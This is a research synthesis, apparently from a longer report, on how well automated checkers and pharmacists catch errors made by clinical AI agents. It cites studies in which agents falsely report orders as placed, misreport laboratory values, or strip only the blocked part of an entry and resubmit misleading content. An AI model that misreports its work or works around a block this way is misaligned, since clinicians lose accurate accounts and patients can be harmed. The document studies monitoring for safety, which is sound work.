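Automated checkers can catch most of the plain mistakes that researchers plant in an agent's work, such as an order for the wrong patient. They do much worse when the agent misreports a number or relies on a plausible but incorrect document. The most direct evidence comes from two experiments in simulated records, one on clinical orders and one on radiology documentation, and neither tested a pharmacy agent.

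An automated checker can be a set of fixed rules or a second language model that reads the agent's work and decides whether it is safe. Hospitals have good reason to want one because either kind can look at everything an agent does, which a busy pharmacist can't.

### How often agents place the right orders

Agents still fail often when they have to act on a record. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks adapted from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The agent has to search the patient's record, decide what to do, place any orders for drugs, tests or referrals, and write up its plan. Each task takes 27 tool calls on average. Software then searches the simulated record for each order and checks details such as the drug, dose and frequency. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and tasks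 have 6.7 checkpoints on average.

The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of the tasks, but only 28% of them on all three attempts. It still led Liu and colleagues' leaderboard on 20 June, with 48.7% on the 13 blood and cancer cases.

That score may be out of date. *InclusionMed* (2026) reran the test on 22 mostly newer models as part of a wider ranking. The ranking's top ten models failed about 14% of the PhysicianBench checkpoints between them. If failures were independent, an agent with that failure rate would complete about 38% of the tasks. Failures probably cluster in the hard tasks, so the real share is likely higher, and the best of the ten may well have beaten GPT-5.5.

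Liu and colleagues compared the failures of the two leading models and found that when orders went wrong, the agent had usually described the right order in its note but never placed it. A doctor who read only the note would think the drug was on its way. Newer models still have trouble placing orders. For the ten leading models in *InclusionMed*, the checkpoints on placing orders had the highest median failure rate of any kind, at 17.4%.

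An agent can also reach the right answer through a flawed process. Scale Labs' *CliniCARE-Bench* tested 16 agent systems on investigations of patient records, and the best got 76.1% of the verdicts right. When a verdict counted only if the process behind it was also sound, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. A checker that checks only final answers would miss these cases.

### Planting one error in a correct run

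In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) measured how well language models check an agent's steps. The study used MedAgentBench, a set of 300 short tasks in a simulated record system with 100 patients. Leading models now complete nearly all of these tasks. *Cura 1T* (2026), a developer's report on its own medical model, lists scores of 94.0% for that model and 93.7% for the best rival.

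Those scores are weaker evidence about orders than they seem. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) points out that MedAgentBench never sends an agent's orders to its record server and instead calculates the score from the transcript. Only three of the original tasks require a medication order, so Ghafouri added 15 in which a patient needs potassium or magnesium.

Ghafouri first collected 193 correct runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. She then made 416 faulty runs by copying these and planting one error in each copy. For example, an agent might look up a patient's magnesium, find that it is low, order a replacement dose and report what it has done. The faulty copy omits the lookup but keeps the order and the report. Agents produced 137 of the correct runs, and Ghafouri scripted the other 56 from the benchmark's reference solutions. The scripted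 runs include 32 of the 34 with a medication order, so the results for medication orders come almost entirely from tidy sequences that no agent produced.

Six language models then judged the correct and faulty versions separately. The main measure is

difference = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct counterparts flagged.

Suppose two checkers each judge 20 pairs. Checker A flags 18 of the faulty runs and 16 of the correct ones. Checker B flags 14 faulty runs and one correct one. B is better at telling faulty runs from correct ones, with a difference of (14 − 1) ÷ 20 = 0.65, against (18 − 16) ÷ 20 = 0.10 for A. A has the higher raw rate, 90% against 70%, but it flags nearly everything. A checker that flagged every run would have a raw rate of 100% and a difference of zero.

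Because the two versions share the same patient and task, a checker that tends to flag a certain kind of task will flag both, so that tendency can't explain a difference between them. Ghafouri also made 60 copies with harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that the models weren't reacting to any change at all. These edits made little difference to the results.

### Which errors the models found

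The table shows how often the six models flagged each type of error when they could read the whole run, and how often the rule-based checker did.

| Planted error | Faulty runs | Flagged by the models, on average | Flagged by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient: a lookup or order uses another patient's number | 60 | 98% | 100% |
| Wrong dose: ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% |
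| Wrong unit: the number stays the same but, say, milliequivalents become milligrams | 60 | 99% | 30% |
| Ignored result: the order contradicts the laboratory value, or a needed order is missing | 60 | 78% | 100% |
| Skipped check: the order goes in without the laboratory lookup that should come first | 38 | 95% | 100% |
| Misreported value: the agent states a number that the record contradicts | 60 | 49% | 70% |
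| False completion: the agent reports an order that it never placed | 60 | 80% | 100% |
| Wrong code: a valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 0% |
| All | 416 | 84% | 71% |

Overall, the difference between the share of errors the models flagged and the share of correct counterparts they flagged was 0.75. It was between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, and between 0.45 and 0.74 for the other four error types, which include skipped checks. A high detection rate alone can hide false alarms. The models flagged 95% of skipped checks, but the difference for that type was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct counterparts.

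Misreported values were the hardest to catch. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts in which a model had called a run safe, and in nine of them the model had written in its explanation that the agent's number contradicted the record. A hospital could avoid some of these misses by failing any run in which a stated value doesn't match the record.

Ghafouri also sorted the errors into four levels of potential harm:

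- no plausible effect on the patient;
- an error that reaches the patient but causes no harm, or calls only for monitoring;
- temporary harm that needs treatment;
- permanent harm, a need for life-saving treatment, or death.

Fixed rules assigned the levels, and no clinician reviewed them. Only 12 errors reached the highest level, and nine of those were tenfold overdoses. Five of the six models flagged all nine. The sixth, MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma model with extra medical training, missed four and did worse overall than the general-purpose Gemma of the same size. A hospital shouldn't assume that a "medical" model is safer, though one comparison can't show that medical training harms a checker.

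The models still raised false alarms. Ghafouri calculates that only a quarter of the best model's warnings would be right if 1% of an agent's runs contained an error, and 63% would be right if 5% did. All six models have openly available weights, so a hospital could run them on its own computers. They are smaller or older than the leading commercial models, and larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, so a current commercial model might do better.

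### What the checker has to read

Ghafouri showed the models different amounts of each run, and they did much better when they saw the whole sequence. When they saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged runs with errors about as often as correct runs, and they flagged more than half of the correct runs. If an error left the answer unchanged, the models could not distinguish the two versions because both looked identical.

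When the models could also see the agent's actions, they began to distinguish the versions but still flagged about 40% of the correct runs. False alarms fell the most, to 7%, when the models could also read what the record system had returned, such as the actual laboratory results. The difference rose by a further 0.39, and by 0.64 for misreported values, because a model can't detect that a reported potassium of 3.9 is wrong without seeing the recorded value of 3.1.

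Giving the checker the agent's own reasoning left the overall difference about the same and lowered the detection of misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because a fluent explanation makes a wrong number look right. A checker seems to do better with the record than with the agent's account of it.

However, these models saw only the entries the agent had fetched. If an agent never opens a letter from the patient's kidney clinic, the checker does not see it either, and the run can look complete and consistent even to a checker that has read every line. To find the letter, the checker has to search the patient's record.

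### Checking each action before it takes effect

Ghafouri's models judged completed runs. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested checks that can stop an agent before it writes anything. They built 48 invented cases in German. In each, an agent had to do one of three jobs: record a finding and who knew about it, prepare the radiology section for a meeting about a cancer patient, or update the status of a recommended follow-up scan. For 43 of the cases, they made a second version in which one document contained a realistic but misleading statement, such as the wrong side of the body in a transfer letter.

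Six agents worked through all 91 versions under three arrangements:

- Permissions only. The system confirmed that the agent had the right role, that its request was valid and that the patient matched.
- Permissions and rules. Eleven fixed rules also checked, for example, that each cited source existed and was current, and that the record documented any phone call the agent mentioned.
- Permissions, rules and a model. A second language model, Gemma-4-31B, then compared each entry with the sources. It looked for contradictions, unsupported certainty, wrong dates and, when the agent reported that it had finished, relevant omissions.

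If a check blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could revise the action up to twice. In one case, a CT scan had shown an unexpected blood clot in the lungs, and nothing in the record showed that anyone had told the patient's doctor. According to an X-ray report from the previous day, someone had passed on a different finding, fluid around the lung, by phone. The agent correctly recorded that nobody had communicated the clot, but it also listed the fluid as communicated, which could have suggested that the doctor already knew the CT results. A rule blocked the entry because the X-ray report belonged to another examination. The agent removed the statement about the fluid and asked for someone to report the clot in person.

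Separate software compared every entry with an answer key that radiologists had agreed on. The main outcome was the share of runs with at least one high-severity error, meaning one that could immediately affect the patient's care.

| Checks | Runs with a high-severity error | Blocked actions | Unnecessary blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 0 | 0 |
| With rules | 16.7% | 196 | 125 (64%) |
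| With rules and a model | 13.2% | 595 | 404 (68%) |

Together, the rules and the model removed about a third of the high-severity errors, a reduction of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5). The reduction with rules alone could be due to chance. These figures are averages over all six agents, an analysis that Eminovic and colleagues call exploratory. The study was too small to show an effect for any single agent.

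The choice of agent mattered more than the checks. With permissions only, the share of runs with a high-severity error ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. Another Claude model helped draft the cases, which could have given Sonnet an advantage, although radiologists later revised all of them.

### Why one misleading case in six still went wrong

With both checks on, 17.4% of the runs with misleading information still ended in a high-severity error, down from 25.0% with permissions only. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of these runs, whether or not an error followed, and 58% of their wrong written statements cited it as the source.

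This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on citations. A rule can confirm that the transfer letter exists, is current and belongs to this patient, but it can't detect that the letter names the wrong side. A pharmacist who follows a link from an agent's summary to an outdated drug list from another hospital could be misled in the same way, because the list matches the summary.

Of 170 runs in which a check correctly blocked something, 41 still ended with a high-severity error. In some of them, the agent removed only the part that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content.

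### What the unnecessary blocks cost

About two-thirds of the blocked actions would have done no harm, but the agents completed their tasks about as often with the checks as without them, mainly because they could revise an entry and try again. The checks added more work for some agents than for others. Model time per run rose from 25 to 30 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 120 to 171 seconds for MiniMax M3, not counting the checker's own time.

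Not every agent recovered from a needless block. In one case the checks unnecessarily blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times. The agent asked for clarification and finished without a high-severity error, but nobody got the summary. A hospital that counted only errors would record that run as a success.

The trade-off looks less favourable in absolute numbers. Of the 546 runs with both checks, roughly 34 fewer ended in a high-severity error than the permissions-only rate would predict. The checks also made 404 unnecessary blocks, or about 12 for each run spared a high-severity error. That burden is small if the agent deals with the blocks itself, and much larger if each one goes to a person.

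Extra checks can also make an agent less successful. In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) ran eight agents with software that tracks their progress, verifies their actions and helps them recover from mistakes. On the PhysicianBench tasks, the software raised the estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts for seven of the eight agents. But on a set of administrative tasks, GPT-5.4's chance fell from 26.7% to 10.5%, although it got more of the intermediate steps right. A hospital should therefore test the agent and its checks together, on its own tasks.

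### Why omissions are hard to see

If an agent invents an allergy, a checker can compare that line with the record. But an omitted allergy leaves no line to compare, so the checker has to work out what should have been there.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether models catch errors in notes that software writes from recorded consultations. They removed, added or altered one fact in correct notes, then measured how often a model scored the flawed note below the correct one, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight model setups, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Different wording, voting among several answers and automatic tuning of the instructions didn't make the models good enough to use.

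The model was better at catching omissions when it first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and raised false alarms on 2.7% of correct notes. Another flagged 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both still missed most omissions, and they did especially badly when the fact remained elsewhere in the note. A checker might similarly miss that a medication summary leaves out the creatinine if the summary still mentions a dose "reduced for kidney function."

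These results seem to conflict with Ghafouri's, in which the models flagged 95% of the skipped laboratory checks. The results probably differ because the order in her tasks depended on a laboratory result, so a model could search for one particular lookup, while Fox and colleagues' models had to find a gap that could be anywhere.

Pharmacists can often supply such a list in advance for a drug such as vancomycin, and software can then require an answer for each item. The list won't help with a fact that nobody thought to include.

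### When the checker makes the same mistake as the agent

A second checker adds little if it fails on the same cases as the first. When Ghafouri combined all six models, the difference rose only from 0.81, for the best single model, to about 0.85. The models tended to miss the same types of error. On misreported values, a majority vote caught 35% of errors while the average model caught 49%, because a majority vote catches an error only when most of the models do.

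A checker built on the same model as the agent may miss the agent's errors because both learned the same mistakes, but the evidence for this is thin so far. Ghafouri's models were less likely to flag runs by agents from their own family, but the gap disappeared once she accounted for the type of error. In the radiology study, Gemma-4-31B was both the checker and one of the six agents. Eminovic and colleagues replaced the checker with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more capable model, for Gemma and one other agent. Claude blocked about half as many actions as Gemma had, but errors did not fall further. With two agents and one run each, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

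Shared evidence may be a bigger danger than shared training. In the carboplatin example, if both models read Wednesday's creatinine, it would help to have the checker fetch the newest result from the laboratory system, but not to buy the checker from another supplier.

Rules and models seem to miss different errors. Ghafouri's rules caught every skipped check and false completion but no wrong codes, while the models caught nearly all the wrong codes. Together, the rules and a majority of the models flagged 97% of the planted errors. These results probably overstate how well the combination would work in practice. Ghafouri designed both the rules and the errors, so the rules may fit these errors better than the ones a real agent makes. Every correct run also had to pass the rules to enter the study, so the rules could not raise a false alarm.

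The rules also flagged nine of 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted. In each, the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. In another patient, the same omission could leave dangerously low potassium untreated.

### What carries over to pharmacy

The timing of the check carries over best from these experiments to hospital pharmacy. When an agent drafts orders, a checker can review each draft before it joins the pharmacist's queue. When an agent only writes summaries, like the one at Advocate Health, the checker can review each summary before the pharmacist reads it.

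The radiology results also suggest where to concentrate checks. All the high-severity errors arose when the agent wrote its entry (45%) or reported that the task was complete (55%), and none while it was searching for information. The corresponding step in infusion chart preparation is when the agent marks a chart as ready. Software could block that status until every required item has a value, a date and a source, and any order the agent claims to have drafted exists. Both experiments support comparing such claims with the record.

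Neither experiment provides much evidence about drug knowledge. The radiology study involved no prescribing, and the medication orders in Ghafouri's study were mostly for potassium and magnesium. No checker had to recognise a dangerous interaction, apply a lifetime dose limit or notice that a regimen had changed.

The experiments also did not test the kind of arithmetic that infusion drugs require. Ghafouri's wrong doses were ten times too high or too low. The outdated creatinine in our carboplatin example produces a 62% overdose, which looks far more ordinary, and a checker would have to repeat the whole calculation with the right inputs to find it. Each faulty run also contained only one planted error in a task of at most eight rounds. A chemotherapy chart takes longer to prepare, and an early mistake can carry into later steps.

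Finally, no clinician worked under time pressure in either study. In the radiology study, a needless block took up nobody's time because the agent handled it. If a pharmacist had to deal with those 404 blocks instead, at half a minute each, they would add an average of about 22 seconds per task, more than twice the median time that Mayo Clinic's pharmacists spent on an order.

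## How well pharmacists catch errors when AI helps them

In the few experiments so far, pharmacists usually caught more errors with AI help than without it, but wrong advice could make them less accurate than working alone. The most carefully controlled experiment tested an easier task than order verification. Pharmacists only had to decide whether the pills in a bottle matched the label, not whether the drug and dose suited the patient.

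### Checking 200 bottles

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) studied 30 US pharmacists, six of whom worked in hospitals. Each pharmacist looked at 200 pairs of photographs online, one of a filled bottle and one of the correct pill, and accepted or rejected the bottle. They had help from an image-recognition model for 100 of the pairs.

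The study randomly assigned each pharmacist to one of two kinds of AI help. Half saw only the model's verdict, shown as four boxes indicating whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a chart of the model's uncertainty. The model made 50 predictions for each photograph, and the chart showed their spread. A single tall peak meant high confidence, and a flat shape meant low confidence.

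The model normally identifies 98.5% of pills correctly, so the researchers chose photographs that it often got wrong. Of the 100 bottles in the AI-assisted checks, 24 held the wrong pill. The model advised rejecting 22 of these and approved the other two. It also advised rejecting 16 of the 76 correctly filled bottles.

| Situation | Correct decisions without AI | With a plain verdict | With uncertainty shown |
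|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pill, AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pill, AI approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All checks | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

On these figures, the average pharmacist missed about 4.5 of 24 wrong pills without AI, 2.3 with the plain verdict and 1.2 with the uncertainty chart. Pharmacists missed fewer errors overall with the AI's help, even though the AI sometimes approved the wrong pill. However, the unassisted checks used different photographs, which may have been harder.

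Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists against the AI's wrong approvals, but the evidence for this is very weak. Each pharmacist saw only two wrong approvals, so each group made about 30 such decisions, and the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is two decisions. The harm from wrong rejections is better established, because each group faced about 240 of them. When the AI wrongly rejected the right pill, pharmacists accepted it 8 to 13 percentage points less often than they did without AI. Rejecting the right pill usually leads to a second check, whereas accepting the wrong one can injure someone.

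The plain verdict did not make pharmacists faster in any of the four situations. Those who saw the uncertainty chart were 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster per bottle than those who saw only the verdict. Age may explain part of that gap, since the plain-verdict group was about seven years older.

### Where the pharmacists looked

Webcams recorded the pharmacists' eye movements during the trial. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, report that pharmacists looked first at the AI's boxes, before either photograph, in about 42% of AI-assisted checks. When the uncertainty chart was on screen, they looked last at that chart in half of the checks, whereas without AI they looked last at the filled bottle in two-thirds.

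Even so, the pharmacists looked at the filled bottle about as often as they did without AI, and for longer when the AI's advice was wrong (a median of 1.30 seconds, against 0.81 when it was right). Many apparently noticed that something did not fit. But rechecking a photograph takes less than a second, while a pharmacist who doubts an AI-written summary may need several minutes to search the record.

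The trial also gave pharmacists unusually good reasons to stay alert. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), pharmacists learned after each AI-assisted check whether their decision had been right, and their trust fell more after an AI error than it rose after a correct answer. The advice was wrong for 18 bottles in 100, so they had frequent reminders not to rely on it. In a hospital, a pharmacist may use hundreds of AI summaries without finding a mistake, and may never hear about any mistakes they missed.

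### Advice before or after the decision

An AI tool can show its advice from the start or only after the pharmacist has decided. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, compared these timings in a study of 50 pharmacists doing the same kind of bottle check. In one set of 100 checks, the advice was visible throughout. In another, the pharmacist decided first, and the AI intervened only if its result differed from the pharmacist's decision. A third set had no AI.

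The pharmacists rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100 after every assisted check. Their ratings changed by about 16 points on average when the AI challenged a decision, compared with 6 when its advice was visible from the start and 3 when it showed no advice because it agreed with the decision. The paper doesn't report accuracy, so it can't show which arrangement helps pharmacists catch more errors.

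The AI intervened in about 1,030 of some 4,770 checks. In roughly 840 of those, or about four out of five, it asked the pharmacist to reconsider a correct decision. A model with its normal accuracy would do this far less often, but a hospital that wants to use an AI as a second opinion should first measure what share of the AI's interruptions challenge correct decisions.

Kim and colleagues also report that trust fell most when the AI challenged a pharmacist who had accepted the right pill. This finding may be mislabelled, because it rests on fewer than 100 observations for each arrangement. The design should have produced about 800, the number the paper lists for the other kind of AI error.

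Experiments in other professions conflict on whether people are more accurate when they decide before seeing advice. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Yin in which physicians who decided first diagnosed cases more accurately. In an experiment by Fogliato, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's findings first, and those who had already decided rarely changed their minds.

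### Background guard or first checker

Before the bottle trial, the same research group asked eight pharmacists how they would want to work with such a system. Zheng, Rowell and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors*, presented three arrangements:

- The AI works in the background and alerts the pharmacist only when it finds a mismatch. The pharmacists expected fewer errors from this but no time saved.
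- The AI checks first and the pharmacist makes the final decision. They expected this to be faster, but worried that they would check less carefully once the AI had approved a bottle.
- The AI checks alone and calls a pharmacist when its confidence is low. This would free the most time, but they were uneasy about high-risk drugs.

The pharmacists generally preferred to let the AI handle low-risk drugs while they stayed closely involved with dangerous ones. But they could not agree on how to measure a drug's risk or what error rate to accept from the AI. They also wanted to see what the AI had checked. One said, "I don't want to be guessing like, did it check the strength".

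Advocate Health's pharmacy agent reads the record before the pharmacist decides, so it is closest to the arrangement in which the AI goes first. The worry about less careful checking applies directly to it. However, none of the eight volunteers had used the system on real patients, so they could only describe what they expected to happen.

### Two tests with prescriptions

In two newer studies, pharmacists judged prescriptions with help from a language model. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, used 213 real prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital, 62 of which senior pharmacists had judged inappropriate. Two junior pharmacists reviewed the prescriptions retrospectively. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked without AI and the other saw the model's warnings.

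The junior pharmacists found 34 of the 62 faulty prescriptions (55%) without AI and 61 (98%) with it. The average review took 1.12 minutes with AI, compared with 2.33 without. The pharmacists must also have dismissed at least ten of the model's 15 false warnings, because they wrongly rejected only five good prescriptions when using it.

However, the model had flagged all 62 faulty prescriptions by itself, so the study can't show whether the pharmacists would have found an error the model missed, which is the main danger with a summary. In 51 of the 62, the drug did not suit the recorded diagnosis, and none involved a clinically significant interaction.

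The second study used a model that missed much more. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave six Singapore pharmacists 40 invented hospital cases with 91 planted errors. The cases were complicated, with a median of 13 medication orders each. Pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.38).

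The pharmacists scored 43% on wrong doses with the model and 52% without it. Ong and colleagues suggest that the model lacked up-to-date dosing guidance. A hospital could probably improve on that with a newer model or a drug database, but the result is still concerning because the pharmacists did not reliably make up for the model's weakness and may have trusted its answers over their own.

Pharmacists assisted by AI may tend to catch the errors it catches and miss the ones it misses. That would help explain why the gain was large in China and uncertain in Singapore. The model in the Chinese study found every faulty prescription on its own, whereas Claude found about half of the planted errors. If pharmacists do tend to miss the same errors as the AI, a hospital can't assume that they will catch whatever its agent misses.

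### Automation bias and what a summary hides

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can cause two kinds of error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that people make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the system did not flag.

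In the vancomycin example, a pharmacist who approves the dose because the summary wrongly describes kidney function as normal makes an error of commission. A pharmacist who never looks for the kidney clinic's letter because the summary doesn't mention it makes an error of omission.

Pharmacists may miss errors because of where they direct their attention, as well as through carelessness. Parasuraman and Manzey explain automation bias this way, in work that *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes. A summary with headings for kidney function, allergies and current drugs directs the pharmacist to those three topics. They may then never open a nurse's note that the patient's hearing is getting worse, a possible side effect of vancomycin. Without the summary, they might have come across the note while looking for something else.

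But a clinician can make the same mistake as an AI without automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared physicians who saw an AI's diagnosis with physicians who did not. When the AI was wrong, 56.9% of those who saw its diagnosis made the same mistake, compared with 40.4% of those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Some cases lead people and models to the same error, so a hospital needs a comparison group before it blames the AI for a pharmacist's mistake.

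Omissions in AI-written summaries seem to be common. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed lists of possible omissions from 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and both confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of them. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 47% of GPT-4's clinical summaries had a clinically relevant omission and 42% had a hallucination. The average potential for harm was low, but some individual errors could still have been dangerous.

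AI summaries can also get dates or the order of events wrong, which was one of the three main kinds of error that *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) found in 103 summaries. In an infusion chart, such a mistake could put the patient in the wrong treatment cycle.

No published experiment appears to have had pharmacists verify orders from AI-written summaries with known omissions. Such an experiment would come closest to how Advocate's pharmacists now work.

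### How many errors get through

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 summaries and 20 of them contain a serious error. A pharmacist who catches 90% of these errors misses 2, while one who relies on the summary and catches 50% misses 10.

That alone does not show whether the agent is dangerous, because pharmacists also miss problems when they search the record themselves. Suppose they would miss 12 serious problems in these 1,000 orders without the agent, and that with good summaries they miss 4 in the other orders.

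| How the pharmacist works | Missed because the summary was wrong | Missed for other reasons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the agent | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| With the agent, catching 90% of its errors | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| With the agent, catching 50% of its errors | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The agent halves the total for the careful reviewer and raises it slightly for the one who relies on the summary. In this example, patients are better off only if pharmacists catch more than 60% of the agent's errors. If pharmacists missed 20 problems without the agent instead of 12, even the less careful reviewer would do better with it. A high miss rate without the agent is plausible, since the juniors in the Chinese study missed 45% of the faulty prescriptions when they worked alone.

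The catch rate may also fall as the agent improves. Suppose a better version makes 5 serious errors in 1,000 summaries, but pharmacists trust it more and catch only half of them. On average, 2.5 errors get through, slightly more than the 2 that got through when the agent made 20 errors and a careful pharmacist caught 18. A hospital that measured only the agent's accuracy would wrongly conclude that this part of the process had become safer.

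### Designing the review

Hospitals can do several things to keep the reviewer attentive, but researchers have tested few of them on order verification.

**Links to the source.** *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A link to the latest creatinine result meets that condition, but a paragraph explaining why a dose is safe may not. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which visual explanations did not cancel out the effect of biased advice. It cites another in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though some of the explanations contained errors. In the Chinese study, each warning came with the relevant passage from the drug's package insert, but no group worked without those passages, so their effect is unknown.

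Links can't reveal omissions, so a hospital could show the pharmacist a short list of possible ones, like the suggestions that two clinicians reviewed in *OmitEHR*. At least one of the clinicians judged 56% of those suggestions to be meaningful omissions. At that rate, a pharmacist shown ten suggestions per summary would read four or five that neither clinician would consider important, so the list would have to be much shorter for routine orders.

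**Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation.** *Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before they see its recommendation. It is unclear whether this makes them more accurate, since the results from physicians and veterinary radiologists conflict. A pharmacist who must judge a whole order first also has to read the record, which uses up most of the time the summary would have saved. A hospital could ask for less, such as having the pharmacist enter the patient's weight and latest creatinine from the record before the vancomycin summary opens. Nobody seems to have tested this.

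In a dedicated queue with reason codes, the pharmacist reviews the agent's output in one place and chooses a reason for each rejection. The codes should distinguish bad orders, which the prescriber has to fix, from bad summaries, which the team that runs the agent has to fix. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* (Zitu, Manne and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that pharmacists caught more reportable errors when the ordering system included a checklist for verifying chemotherapy. That evidence supports structured review, but not reason codes in particular. The paper's review of 19 studies also found that researchers reported inconsistently how often clinicians accepted or overrode a model's output.

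Pharmacists enter a reason code only after noticing a problem, so the codes don't capture the errors they miss. The Chinese study compared every warning that a pharmacist dismissed with the experts' answer. A hospital could do the same with a sample of its rejections and with summaries that pharmacists accepted.

**Mandatory confirmation for high-risk drugs.** For drugs such as chemotherapy, potassium or vancomycin, the software could block an order until the pharmacist has confirmed certain values from the record. The pharmacists in the focus groups favoured closer human review of risky drugs, but no trial has tested mandatory confirmation with an AI-written summary. It would probably work best for a few drugs, because pharmacists are likely to click through a confirmation that appears on every order, as clinicians do with other frequent warnings.

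**Limits on workload.** Tsai and colleagues describe several explanations for why people become less vigilant over time, including overload, fatigue, and boredom with repetitive work. An agent could reduce the overload but worsen the boredom. No study appears to have established how many AI summaries a pharmacist can safely review in an hour. In the Chinese study, the time per prescription halved, but the study did not test what happens if managers then double the number of prescriptions. Without that test, a hospital has no good reason to assume that accuracy would stay the same.

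**Planted errors.** A hospital can occasionally insert a known mistake into a summary and record whether the pharmacist finds it. The pharmacists in the focus groups suggested this kind of test, mainly to build trust in the system. It would also measure the catch rate used in the example above. The software has to reveal each planted error before anyone can release the order, or the test could harm a patient.

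There is no published evidence that planted errors keep pharmacists vigilant during live order verification. The measured catch rate is also imprecise while few errors have been planted. If pharmacists find 16 of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The planted errors should include omissions as well as false statements, since pharmacists may be much better at finding one than the other.

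### Reviewing only the exceptions

Some people want pharmacists to read only the orders that an AI flags. There is a strong argument that this would make better use of pharmacists' attention. Pharmacists and prescribers at Mayo Clinic changed or stopped only about 2% of orders, and the median review took 10 seconds. If software picked out the 100 most doubtful orders in every 1,000, a pharmacist could spend 100 seconds on each in the time it takes to review all 1,000 at 10 seconds each. Ong and colleagues propose such a screening step for hospitals with too few pharmacists.

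If pharmacists check only the orders that the AI flags, nobody sees the errors it misses. In Ong and colleagues' test, the model alone caught 52% of the serious errors. At that rate, if 20 orders in 1,000 were seriously wrong, about 10 of them would reach patients, however carefully pharmacists read the flagged orders.

Pharmacists who reviewed every case without the model found only about 44% of the serious errors in that test. Those who reviewed every case with its help found 66%, which was also more than the model found alone. A hospital that has enough pharmacists would therefore give up some safety by showing them only the exceptions. A hospital with no pharmacist available at night might still be better off with screening than with no check.

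The focus groups considered having the AI alert a pharmacist whenever its confidence is low. That would help with blurred photographs and ambiguous notes, but not with the outdated creatinine value in the carboplatin example. That value looks clear and normal, so an automated checker could miss the problem too.

Exception-only review can also look safer than it is. Pharmacists would see mostly correct flags, while missed errors would leave no record unless someone later connected a patient's injury to the order. Reading a random sample of the unflagged orders would let the hospital estimate how many errors are missed, but the rest would still go out unread. If 900 unflagged orders contain 10 serious errors, a pharmacist who reads 5% of them will find, on average, one error for every 1,800 unflagged orders, even if they recognise every error they see.

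US inspectors expect a pharmacist to review nearly every order before the first dose, so a hospital would also need them to accept exception-only review. The focus groups' preferences and Mayo's results both suggest that a hospital trying it should start with low-risk drugs. Pharmacists should still open every order for vancomycin or carboplatin.

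## What regulators and professional bodies require

A US hospital can probably let an agent summarise records for its pharmacists without FDA review of the software. Federal law exempts some decision support software from medical device rules, largely because a clinician can check the basis of its advice. Medicare's rules and state pharmacy law apply to the hospital either way. Most of what professional bodies have published about agents is voluntary.

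### The FDA's four conditions

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The agency explains how it reads the law in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance of 29 January that replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. The guidance binds nobody, but the statute does. Software is exempt only if it meets all four conditions:

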